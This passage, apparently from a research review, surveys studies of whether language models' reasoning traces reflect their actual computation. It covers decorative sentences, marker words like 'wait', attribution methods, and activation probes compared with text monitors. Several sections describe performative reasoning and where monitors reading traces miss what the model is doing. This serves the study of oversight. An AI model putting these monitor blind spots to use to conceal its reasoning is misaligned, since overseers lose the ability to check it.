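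Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, return to forced answers, which need much less compute than resampling, but run two tests on each sentence. They alter a sentence by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from the numbers in it. Then they make the model answer immediately and record its confidence in the answer it gave after the full trace, whether or not that answer was right.

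Necessity is the change in confidence between the original and altered sentence when everything before it is intact. Sufficiency is the same difference after the researchers have altered the numbers in all the earlier sentences as well. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two, ignoring signs:

score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Sentence 6 of the pencil trace is "So the school starts with 204 pencils." Suppose that, with the earlier sentences intact, the model's confidence in 174 is 0.95 and falls to 0.90 if sentence 6 says 206. Necessity is the difference, 0.05, which is small because the model can still get 204 from the earlier steps. Suppose also that, with the earlier numbers altered, its confidence in 174 is 0.50 with the original sentence 6 and 0.20 with the altered one. Sufficiency is 0.30, so the score is the average, (0.05 + 0.30)/2 = 0.175.

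Zhao and colleagues call sentences with very low scores "decorative". The 2026 version of their paper covers recent models and sets the threshold at 0.005, so the two changes in confidence for a decorative sentence add up to at most one percentage point. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, nearly 60% of sentences from Qwen3.6-35B scored at or below this threshold, as did about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. In an older 7-billion-parameter model's traces on AIME problems, only 6.4% of sentences scored above 0.3.

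A low score doesn't by itself show that a sentence is "decorative". A strong model may be able to answer some of these problems without a reasoning trace, in which case no sentence could make much difference. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* excludes traces where the model can answer correctly without reasoning. Also, most of the low-scoring sentences were ordinary calculations, so the finding isn't specific to displays of doubt.

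### Checks with no measurable effect

Some self-checks scored close to zero. In one trace, a model calculated that the side of an octagon was about 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute," tried to evaluate the expression more accurately, and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of the check scored below 0.005. In another trace, altering a check of a trigonometric identity changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion.

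A check that confirms the answer should usually have low necessity, because confirming an answer rarely changes it. The sufficiency test is more informative because it gives the check an error to correct. Zhao and colleagues found that when the earlier numbers were wrong and the check was right, the model sometimes still gave the wrong answer and sometimes followed the check and corrected itself.

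The researchers could also influence whether the model used a check. They computed the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring sentences, then added this difference to the model's activations at checks the model had ignored. With the best choice of layer, this corrected the answer in about 51% of cases. The text of each check stayed the same, so a monitor reading it could not have known whether the model was using the check.

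### A sentence with no numbers

A sentence like "Wait, let me check" has no numbers to alter, so Zhao and colleagues delete it instead when computing the True-Thinking Score. The necessity test then compares the model's confidence just after the sentence with its confidence without it.

In both versions, the model has to answer before it can do any checking. Suppose it writes "Wait, let me check" after sentence 4 of the pencil trace and then finds the mistake. "Wait, let me check" would probably score close to zero, because 74 is still uncorrected at that point, though the correction itself could score highly. A low score for a sentence that announces a check therefore doesn't show that the check was useless. The forced answers in the binary problem have the same limitation.

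A correction that contains numbers raises a different problem. The altered version of sentence 5 might read "Wait, 7 times 12 is 86, not 73." Both versions contain "Wait", so the score measures the effect of the numbers, not of the marker.

### Pruning by score

The scores can be used to shorten traces. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the sentences from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and gave the rest back to the model, it kept most of its accuracy. Deleting the highest-scoring sentences first made accuracy drop quickly. This is some evidence that the scores measure something real, but later sentences tended to score higher, so the remaining half may often have contained the answer or the calculation just before it. In a similar test, Papamichalis and Ruane found that stated answers accounted for a quarter to a half of the accuracy.

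The researchers then trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 of its own traces with half the sentences removed.

| Model | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| After training on pruned traces | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

This reduced reasoning length by one third, from 732 tokens to 488, although the abstract gives the reduction as 66%. Since 488 is about 67% of 732, the abstract's figure seems to be the share of tokens left rather than the share removed. On GSM8K the reduction was 20%. The result is still useful because accuracy held steady on one benchmark and rose on the other.

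### Later attribution methods

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each part of a trace depends on each earlier part. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes one part at a time, leaves the rest of the text unchanged and records how much the model's probability for each later part falls. For example, deleting sentence 3 of the pencil trace should lower the probability of "not 74" in sentence 5. The model doesn't generate any new text, so a trace of 144 sentences needs roughly 144 passes through the model instead of 14,400 continuations. But because the later text is fixed, the method can't show whether the model would have reached the answer another way.

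The evaluation tested the rankings by deleting the highest-ranked earlier units and measuring how much less likely a later unit became. On grade-school problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of Bogdan and colleagues' sentence-masking method, depending on the model. This evaluation favors AttriCoT because it measures nearly the same thing that AttriCoT uses to rank the units.

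Wei and colleagues asked several language models to read a trace and rank its earlier units by importance. The best of these rankings scored only 43% to 71% as high as AttriCoT's, so a model reading a trace can easily misidentify which parts mattered.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness of deleting text. If someone deletes sentence 5 of the pencil trace, the correction, but leaves sentence 6, the model can still use the "204" there to answer 174. The correction then looks unnecessary, although the 204 depended on it. Resampling avoids this, but the model may write the correction again.

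Li and colleagues try to avoid both problems by changing the model instead of the text. For each step, they train a copy of the model to be less likely to write that step. They give the copy only the text before the step and measure how its confidence in an answer has changed. In two distilled DeepSeek models, this training changed the answer much more often for high-scoring steps than for low-scoring ones, while accuracy on unrelated questions was similar for both groups.

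Using the scores in reinforcement learning shortened responses by up to 62% and increased average accuracy. The method is less convincing for a sentence like "Wait, let me check," because training a model not to write those words might only teach it to introduce the same check in a different way.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, cut traces at successive points, sampled 128 continuations from each and recorded the share that reached the correct answer. This share often rose sharply after a mathematical insight, such as noticing that two unknowns had to be equal, and fell when the model followed an unproductive tangent. It sometimes also jumped at a step that looked trivial.

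Most of the traces they examined closely came from Qwen2.5 models, which write more concisely than reasoning models. The sharp rises they could explain depended on the mathematical content of a step. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Bogdan and colleagues' emphasis on planning and doubt, since a plan to convert a number to decimal could also count as an insight.

### From sentences to words

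None of these studies scores the same sentence with and without its marker. A score for uncertainty can't replace that comparison, as the binary problem's transcript shows. Nine of its 74 sentences open with "Wait" or "But wait", and GPT-4o labelled five of these as uncertainty, two as recalled facts, one as a plan and one as a check. The transcript has 13 uncertainty sentences in total, including "There's a discrepancy here" and "I must have made a mistake somewhere". As a way of finding them, "wait" has a precision of 56% and a recall of 38%, so a monitor that searched for it would miss most of them, even if every one were vital to the answer.

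Bogdan and colleagues' resampling method also tends to exclude the comparison needed to measure the effect of a discourse marker. "Wait, 7 times 12 is 84, not 74" and "7 times 12 is 84, not 74" have nearly the same meaning, so if the model wrote the second in place of the first, the similarity filter would probably discard it.

Zhao and colleagues do use words to classify their low-scoring sentences. "Check" and "verify" are among the signs of verification, and "therefore" and "thus" are among the signs of a restatement. But the published breakdown covers only these sentences. If 10% of them were restatements, we couldn't tell whether restatements were more likely than other sentences to score low unless we knew whether they made up 5% or 20% of all sentences.

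An experiment by Macar and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of wording. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant, grouped similar sentences from 500 traces for each version of a CV, and measured how the probability of an interview changed after each group. For one CV, "But the question is whether to interview" raised the probability by 4.9 percentage points, while "But the job is mid-level" lowered it by 1.0. Both sentences open with "But", so the marker alone can't explain the difference.

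Some groups contain little except a marker. "Hmm" lowered the probability of an interview by 0.7 points for one CV and 1.4 for another. "Okay, let's see" lowered it for two CVs and raised it by 2.0 points for a third. These changes are small, and the researchers listed only the groups with the largest effects for each CV, so some may be noise.

Inference markers can predict the answer very well while having little influence on it. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time, but Macar and colleagues found that its causal effect was tiny because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. A monitor could use this sentence to reliably identify what the model has decided, but not to find out why.

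In a separate experiment, they gave a distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. "Wait" appeared 30% less often than without the hint, which they took as a sign that the hint affected when the model backtracked. A monitor that treated "wait" as a sign of trouble would therefore have raised fewer alarms on the traces biased by the hint.

Other studies compare where markers appear with where the answer changes. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* scores each sentence by how much it increases the model's confidence in an answer. In a typical trace from one OpenAI model, the largest increase was 4.6 times the second largest. "Wait" and "but" were common before and after the largest increase, so neither word alone indicates whether the answer has settled. Hwang and colleagues label a "wait" as "rethink" if it comes before the jump in the answer's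 probability and "recall" if it comes after. Because these labels depend on position, a reader can't tell which one applies from the word alone.

Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by taking sentences that open with "Wait", deleting only that word and sampling 100 continuations from each version. For sentence 5 of the pencil trace, the effect would probably be small, because the correction is complete without the word. They could also cut the trace immediately after "Wait" and compare the continuations with those from just before it. The marker could have a much larger effect there, because the model hasn't yet written a correction. AttriCoT lets its user choose the units, so it could also treat each marker as a unit, although it would measure only the effect on text that the model had already written.

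## What happens to the answer after a marker

Attribution studies alter a trace to find out which sentences matter. A simpler approach tracks the model's answer through an unaltered trace and counts how many reflections are confirmatory (the answer stays the same) and how many are corrective (a wrong answer becomes right). It can cover many thousands of traces, but it only shows what follows a marker, not what the marker causes.

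### Finding the answers inside a trace

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a language model read each trace line by line and list every line that answers the problem or leaves only a trivial step, such as simplifying a fraction. They call these candidate answers and treat the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection, whatever words it contains. Human annotators checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94%, although this doesn't show how many candidates the model missed.

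In the pencil trace, the first candidate is the 174 in sentence 7 and the second is the 174 in sentence 8. "Therefore the answer is 174" would count as a confirmatory reflection, even though it contains no check. The correction in sentence 5 wouldn't count, because the model hadn't reached an answer yet. The labelling instructions in *Self-Verification Dilemma* are stricter about restatements. They exclude conclusions like this, and also "Let me think again", which only states an intention to check.

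Kang and colleagues applied their method to eight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 traces per model from five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. The rest of the reflections replaced one wrong answer with another or a right answer with a wrong one.

The 2% figure makes correction look rarer than it is, because most of the answers were already right and couldn't be corrected. Comparing the first candidate with the final answer gives a different impression. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

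| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |

On MATH500, two thirds of the errors in first answers were gone by the final answer. Some of these apparent corrections may be extraction errors. If the extractor mistook an intermediate result for the first answer, a correct final answer would look like a correction. An extraction error rate of 6% is large enough to matter when the gain is 5 points. On AIME 2024, continuing after the first answer hardly helped.

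The gain averaged between 1.4 and 3.5 points across the benchmarks, depending on the model. Based on the published averages, the text after the first answer took up about 15% to 41% of the tokens.

Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on traces with different proportions of corrections, from none to all. The proportion had no clear effect on how often a right candidate answer followed a wrong one. That rate stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%.

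### Easy and hard problems

The paper concludes that models reflect more on easier problems. Six of the eight models did, if reflection is measured by the number of candidate answers. Qwen3-8B, for example, stated an average of 6.9 candidates on MATH500 and 4.3 on the harder AIME 2024. But all eight models wrote more tokens after their first answer on AIME 2024 than on MATH500. Qwen3-8B averaged 3,676 tokens on AIME 2024 and 2,345 on MATH500.

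Traces for easy problems are short, so those 2,345 tokens were 48% of the average MATH500 trace, while the 3,676 were 26% of the average AIME trace. The model repeated its answer more often on easy problems and spent a larger share of the trace doing so, but it wrote less in total. This needn't conflict with Yan and colleagues' finding that a small model reflected more on hard questions, because they also counted reflections before the first answer.

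### Reflections that affirm earlier work

Liu, Shen and colleagues studied reflections that affirm something the model has already written, which they call self-affirmation reflections. These can occur before the model has an answer, for instance when it checks that it has understood the problem. The researchers split traces at blank lines and used a language model to label which steps were reflections. They then gave this labelling model the steps surrounding each reflection and used it to judge whether the result affirmed the earlier content. Most self-affirmation reflections contain a phrase like "that's correct", but some only repeat an earlier conclusion, and these were harder for the labelling model to recognise.

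Many of the reflections that affirm earlier work open with "Wait". Others open with "But", and in 38% of those the next word is "wait", so a tool that checks only the first word would miss that "wait". Reflections that don't affirm earlier work also open with "Wait", so the word alone isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart.

Self-affirmation reflections tend to open with a less probable word than other reflections do, and the researchers' selective ban relied on this difference. It helps a little in telling the two kinds apart, but their probabilities overlap, and the pattern can break down when a model gets stuck. In one trace, the model affirmed its work repeatedly, and the opening word became more probable as it did so. The researchers left such loops out of their main analysis.

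### Changes of strategy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for something bigger than a check, namely places where a model abandons one approach and adopts another. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models by reinforcement learning and tested them every 50 steps. This produced more than a million traces on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free one of them.

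To detect a shift, they searched each trace for phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "misread". If they found one, GPT-4o judged whether the model had really revised its plan, and doubtful cases counted as no shift. On a test set of 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators 90% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 70% of the time. The annotators' instructions excluded small arithmetic fixes, so sentence 5 of the pencil trace wouldn't count as a shift.

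Only 6.3% of traces contained a shift. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, traces with a shift were right 2.6% of the time and those without were right 16.4% of the time. This comparison is misleading, because about 83% of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. The results for each task are quite different:

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
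|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The prompt may explain why shifts appeared to help on the crosswords. It included an instruction to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" if an attempt failed, and a worked example of a change of approach. One of the paper's published examples of a helpful shift has the same clue as the worked example and nearly the same solution, so the model was probably copying.

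Shifts may also be rare because of the setup. The mathematics prompt limited responses to 750 tokens. With matching prompts, DeepSeek-R1 changed strategy in about 5% of its mathematics traces, according to the paper's tables (the figure in the text is 0.25% at most), and solved only a little over half of the MATH500 problems. A much smaller model distilled from R1 solved 92.6% of them when Liu, Shen and colleagues allowed it up to 32,000 tokens, of which it used about 4,100 on average. The R1 traces in the shift study were probably too short to be typical.

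d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also define a formal "aha moment". Earlier versions of the model must have nearly always failed the problem and rarely changed strategy on it, and the current version must do better in responses with a shift than in its responses overall. In mathematics and crosswords, fewer than 0.6% of the combinations of problem and model version qualified under the thresholds that their search selected. Even these may be partly luck, since several of the published examples depend on one shifted response out of eight.

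### Markers in right and wrong traces

Hwang and colleagues compared traces by the words that open their paragraphs. At each blank line, they recorded the probability the model gave to each possible next word, whether or not the model wrote it, and averaged each word's probabilities over the trace. They used 230 questions from AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH500. The table gives the averages for traces with right and wrong final answers. A dash means the paper doesn't list that word for that model.

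| Word | R1-32B, right | R1-32B, wrong | QwQ-32B, right | QwQ-32B, wrong | s1.1-32B, right | s1.1-32B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Wait | 15.4% | 25.8% | – | – | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 18.4% |
| The | 5.0% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 8.5% | – | – |

R1-32B is DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, trained on about 800,000 examples. s1.1, a successor to the model Muennighoff and colleagues used for budget forcing, was trained on only about 1,000 of R1's traces. All three models probably started from the same base model, yet "The" goes with right answers in one and wrong answers in another. By contrast, the lists for distilled DeepSeek models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters are nearly the same. Training data therefore seems to matter more than size, at least among Qwen models, the only ones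 in the study.

Trace length might explain part of the pattern. Suppose every trace has exactly one paragraph that opens with "Therefore". The word then opens 5% of the paragraphs in a trace of 20 paragraphs and 1.7% in a trace of 60. Wrong answers often come from longer traces, so the difference in length alone could link "Therefore" to right answers. The same explanation could apply to "First", which also had a higher probability in traces with right answers.

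The researchers then subtracted the probabilities of words linked to wrong answers from those of words linked to right ones. In R1-32B, this difference correlated at 0.99 with the model's stated confidence, although the calculation seems to use averages for a handful of confidence levels. The correlation was 0.58 with a confidence measure based on the token probabilities in each trace.

They also used the difference to discard the least promising fifth of 32 attempts at each AIME problem before combining the answers. With this method, QwQ-32B solved two more of the 30 problems than with an ordinary majority vote, s1.1 solved one more, and R1-32B solved the same number.

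### Why a useful word can look harmful

Suppose a model tries the pencil problem 1,000 times and gets 7 times 12 wrong in 200 of the attempts. In 100 of these it writes "Wait", and it corrects the error in 60 of them. In the other 100 it doesn't write "Wait" and leaves the error uncorrected. The remaining 800 attempts are correct and never contain "Wait". Attempts with "Wait" are right 60% of the time and attempts without it 89% of the time, even though every successful correction came after a "Wait".

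Differences in difficulty between problems have the same effect, as they do for hedging words. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reduced this bias by comparing traces on the same problem. In mathematics, the accuracy gap between traces with and without a shift shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3 for the 1.5B Qwen model and from 37.9 to 8.3 for the 7B one. So problem difficulty probably explains more than half of the gap. The remaining gap could mean that shifts do harm, but it could also arise as it does in the pencil example, where all 1,000 attempts are at the same problem.

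Hwang and colleagues provide more direct evidence by banning the words. R1-32B scored 81.0% without a ban, 80.2% when they banned words linked to right answers, and 77.3% when they banned words linked to wrong answers, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But". QwQ-32B scored 74.7%, 73.2% and 70.1% under the same conditions. These two models did worse without the words linked to wrong answers, as one would expect if those words help with recovery. But the banned words also included "In" and "If", so the loss of hesitation markers may not explain the whole drop.

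The s1.1 model showed the opposite pattern. It scored 70.2% with no words banned, 74.9% with the words linked to right answers banned, and 71.2% with the words linked to wrong answers banned. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the model had copied the words from a small training set without learning to use them robustly.

### Triggering a second attempt

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested whether reconsidering could help by asking models to try again after a first response, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The 1.5B model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 right answers wrong. Crossword accuracy rose by only half a point, and Rush Hour accuracy stayed close to zero.

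The gain in mathematics was largest where the first response had high average token entropy. Among the 20% of responses with the highest entropy, accuracy rose from 19.7% to 35.1%, compared with 35.9% to 41.8% among the rest. Spontaneous shifts didn't reliably improve accuracy, even at high entropy.

Two differences help reconcile these results. Spontaneous shifts tend to occur in traces that are already going badly, whereas the researchers triggered a second attempt regardless of how the first was going. The triggered attempt also gave the model a new response in which to solve the problem, while a spontaneous shift left it only the rest of the original response.

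However, the researchers did not compare the results with a second attempt made without the added sentence. If high entropy often means that an attempt went unusually badly for that problem, a plain retry would also tend to do better. The role of entropy is also uncertain. When the researchers controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, entropy barely predicted accuracy on the second attempt in the main data. It did predict accuracy in a smaller test with three differently worded prompts, one of which began with "Actually" and didn't contain "wait". The intervention raised the 7B Qwen model's accuracy by 6.0 points but lowered the 8B Llama model's by 4.2.

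### The jump in the answer's probability

Stated answers reveal only the point at which a model commits to an answer in writing. To follow the answer more closely, Hwang and colleagues cut traces at successive points, prompted the model to answer at each one, and calculated the probability of the correct answer by multiplying the probabilities of its digits. If the correct answer is 174 and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.9, then "7" 0.8 and then "4" 0.9, the probability of 174 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65.

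At each point, they subtracted the average of the four readings before it from the average of the four after it. The point with the largest difference is the probability jump. For example, if the readings are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 before a point and 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95 after it, the difference is 0.85. Every trace has such a point, but the rise was consistently sharp in traces that reached the right answer.

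Before the jump, "wait" often introduces a new idea, as in "Wait, but actually", while after it the word more often introduces a double-check. The s1.1 model wrote about 1.5 times as many "wait"s before the jump as R1-32B did, and spread them over a longer stretch of the trace. A "wait" from R1-32B was about four times as likely as one from s1.1 to be followed, within 384 tokens, by a rise of more than 80 percentage points. Only 1.6% of the "wait"s from s1.1 came before a rise of nearly 100 points.

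Hwang and colleagues take this to mean that about 1,000 traces are enough to teach a model to write "wait" but not when the word is useful. That is plausible, but R1-32B is also the stronger model. If it solves problems sooner, more of its "wait"s will fall just before a jump even if they don't cause it.

### The smoke alarm

A check that nearly always confirms the answer could still be worth the extra tokens if it catches an occasional error. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means a quarter more errors. Letting it continue to the third candidate on problems that a classifier expected to need correction raised accuracy to 81.8% and reduced the token saving to 24.5%. The small model that detected the answers may have caused part of the accuracy loss by stopping some traces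 too early.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) argues against the smoke-alarm view. It examines 1,704 steps that it classifies as confabulated, in 314 responses. The model's committed answer never changed during these steps, and the paper argues that genuine checks would have overturned at least some answers. But corrections are rare, and zero changes in 314 responses is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 1%. If the answers were mostly right, even perfect checks would have changed few of them.

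The paper's other result is harder to explain away. The answer's probability changed by less than 0.001 in 90% of the steps. The average probability was 0.85, so a check that found no error could often have made the model more confident.

To test whether a model's hesitation responds to errors, Kou and colleagues planted errors in solutions. One model wrote "wait" about three times as often after flawed solutions as after sound ones, so its hesitation did respond to errors. But Zhao and colleagues found that a model can write a correct check and still give the wrong answer.

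### Using markers to locate reasoning

If most checks are confirmatory, a search for "wait" will mainly find places where the answer stays the same. At a corrective rate of 2%, a reader would have to read about 50 reflections to find one correction. Kang and colleagues didn't count markers, so the rate could be different for reflections that contain one. Comparing the answers themselves is a better way to find corrections to a stated answer, and it requires a model to extract them but no list of words.

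Changes of strategy may also occur without a marker. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that human readers found none in 100 mathematics responses without their cue phrases, but with a sample that small, the true rate in such responses could be as high as 3%. The detector found changes of strategy in only 2.6% of the same model's mathematics traces, so it could be missing about half of these changes.

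If "wait" is mainly a sign that an attempt is going wrong, it is more useful for choosing which traces to examine than for choosing which sentences to examine within a trace. A trace with many uses of the word would be worth reading in full, including the steps before the first "wait", where the error may be. Deleting the word or penalising the model for writing it would then be a mistake, because the underlying problem would remain and the model might recover from it less often.

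On the smoke-alarm reading, markers instead show where a model checked its work. But a monitor would need to know how often the model notices its errors before treating a confirmatory "wait" as evidence that the answer is right. Counting confirmatory checks can't provide that rate, because a thorough check of a right answer and an empty check both leave the answer unchanged.

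## What the model's internal states show around markers

The model's activations might help distinguish a thorough check from an empty one. Some researchers use probes to predict the model's answer before it appears and compare that prediction with what the model writes. Others look for whatever in the activations makes the model write "wait", then strengthen or weaken it to see whether the reasoning changes.

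### How a probe reads the coming answer

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They used four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of a broad test of academic knowledge) and GPQA Diamond.

Their probe takes one layer's activations at every token so far, gives each token a weight, and turns the weighted average into a probability for each option. They cut traces at random points and trained the probe to predict the option the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct. They could then run the probe at any point in a new trace.

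The probe's accuracy depended on averaging across tokens. On R1's MMLU traces, it predicted the final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions, while a simpler probe that read one token at a time reached 31.9%, barely above chance. An averaging probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, which suggests that the real probe was reading the answer from the activations rather than working it out itself.

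The researchers compared the probe with two other methods. One forced the model to answer immediately after each step (a paragraph, in this study). The other used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor, which read the text so far and predicted which option the model would choose, or answered "N/A" if the text didn't indicate one.

### Recall questions and science questions

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, well before the monitor could predict the model's answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and averaged the differences in slope to get a score. If the monitor's accuracy rose steadily by 0.6 over the trace and the probe's by 0.1, the score would be 0.5. A score near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the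 activations do.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, this fits the idea that reasoning is often performative on questions that mainly require recall and genuine on questions that require several steps. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose score on the science questions is still about half its MMLU score. The monitor's instructions to prefer "N/A" to a guess probably widen the early gap, but they were the same for both sets of questions, so they don't explain the difference between the sets.

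*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* concludes instead that model family matters more than task difficulty. Gemma 4 26B usually settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The two results may still be compatible, because the paper excludes traces where the model needs no reasoning to answer correctly, and those are the traces that make MMLU look most performative.

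The same study changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces after the point where the answer had settled. Changing 20% of them left the answer unchanged in 95% of runs, and changing half left it unchanged in 72%. So the later text usually has little effect, but enough errors in it can still overturn a settled answer.

### One performative trace and one genuine one

In one of the two R1 traces from MMLU that Boppana and colleagues describe in detail, the question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

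The second question is what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe initially predicted option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 discussed the options. At step 38, R1 began discussing the differences between the two versions and corrected itself. The probe's prediction switched to another option at about the same time.

In both traces, the model appears to weigh four options. Only the probe's readings show that its answer changed in one trace but not the other.

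### Decisions and upcoming words

A probe's reading can change even when the model's eventual answer doesn't. Suppose the model is about to write "Wait, could it be 164?" but will then reject that number and answer 174. Its activations must still contain whatever it needs to produce "164", and a probe might pick up that number.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers to test how early a model's final answer can be predicted from its activations. They took activations from just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in correct traces that hadn't yet mentioned the right one. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the next candidate the model would name and another to predict its final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, where chance was 23.4%, and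 the second was right 22.1% of the time, close to its chance level of 18.6%. At the conclusion, accuracy in predicting the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it and 85.7% one token before.

The pattern reversed on 467 MMLU questions, where Qwen3-8B wrote a full reasoning trace and the probe could use all of it. The final answer was then much easier to predict than the next mention. This is closer to the setup of Boppana and colleagues, whose probe also gave a confident prediction on the "New World Order" question before R1 started discussing the options. But the model, the task and the type of probe all changed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues can't say which change caused the reversal. A brief shift right after a "wait" is the hardest kind to interpret, because models often name another option there.

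### Turning points and confidence

Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label three kinds of turning point: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout, which were 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514. The table shows turning points per step.

| Turning point | R1, always confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, always confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
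|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

The paper's abstract claims that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. The figures support a much weaker claim. R1's traces contain about 2 turning points per 100 steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5 when it wasn't. The second group would also include traces without large shifts, such as one where the probe's confidence rose from 85% to 99%. The two groups contain different questions, so question difficulty may account for part of the difference, as it does for hedging words.

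The researchers also tested whether turning points occur close to changes in the probe's reading. They defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading option's probability from one step to the next, and looked at the following 10 steps. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, but this was not the case on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts on MMLU and appeared in 35% of the stretches without a shift, but on GPQA Diamond they were less common after a shift than in stretches without one. Turning points also tended to come before shifts in GPT-OSS, but R1 showed almost no such tendency. Other thresholds and window lengths gave substantially different results.

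Even the positive results on MMLU may not mean that turning points tend to follow shifts in the probe's confidence. If that confidence stays above 90% throughout a trace, the trace can't contain a 20-point shift, so all its steps fall into the comparison group. These traces also have fewer turning points, which alone would make turning points look more common after shifts. In a summary of the work, Boppana and colleagues write that individual turning points "do not reliably coincide with shifts in probe confidence".

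None of this applies directly to a list of marker words. Gemini's instructions limited turning points to "genuine course changes", which should exclude many double-checks that open with "wait". But they also gave "Wait", "Actually" and "Hmm" as typical signs, so the labels depend partly on wording. Gemini labelled 3.8% of R1's steps on MMLU as turning points, whereas Yan and colleagues' keywords flagged 15.8% of the steps in their traces. The models and questions differ, but a word list would probably flag many more steps than Gemini did, and the additional steps could relate differently to confidence.

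### Features that promote "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues looked for what leads a model to write the word "wait", rather than probing for the answer. They used a crosscoder, which breaks down the activations of two models into a shared list of features. Each feature is a direction in the activations that is usually inactive. The two models were DeepSeek's distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters and its base model. Some features mattered mostly in one model, and others in both.

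The crosscoder had 32,768 features. To score them, the researchers took traces that stopped just before "wait" and estimated how much setting each one to zero separately would reduce the probability of "wait". If the probability were 0.40 with a feature and 0.25 without it, the score would be 0.15. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they approximated the score by multiplying each feature's strength by how sensitive the word's probability was to it. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

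They then steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations as it wrote. They did this with all 100 features at ten strengths, some negative, on a single problem, which was to find three primes that add up to 100.

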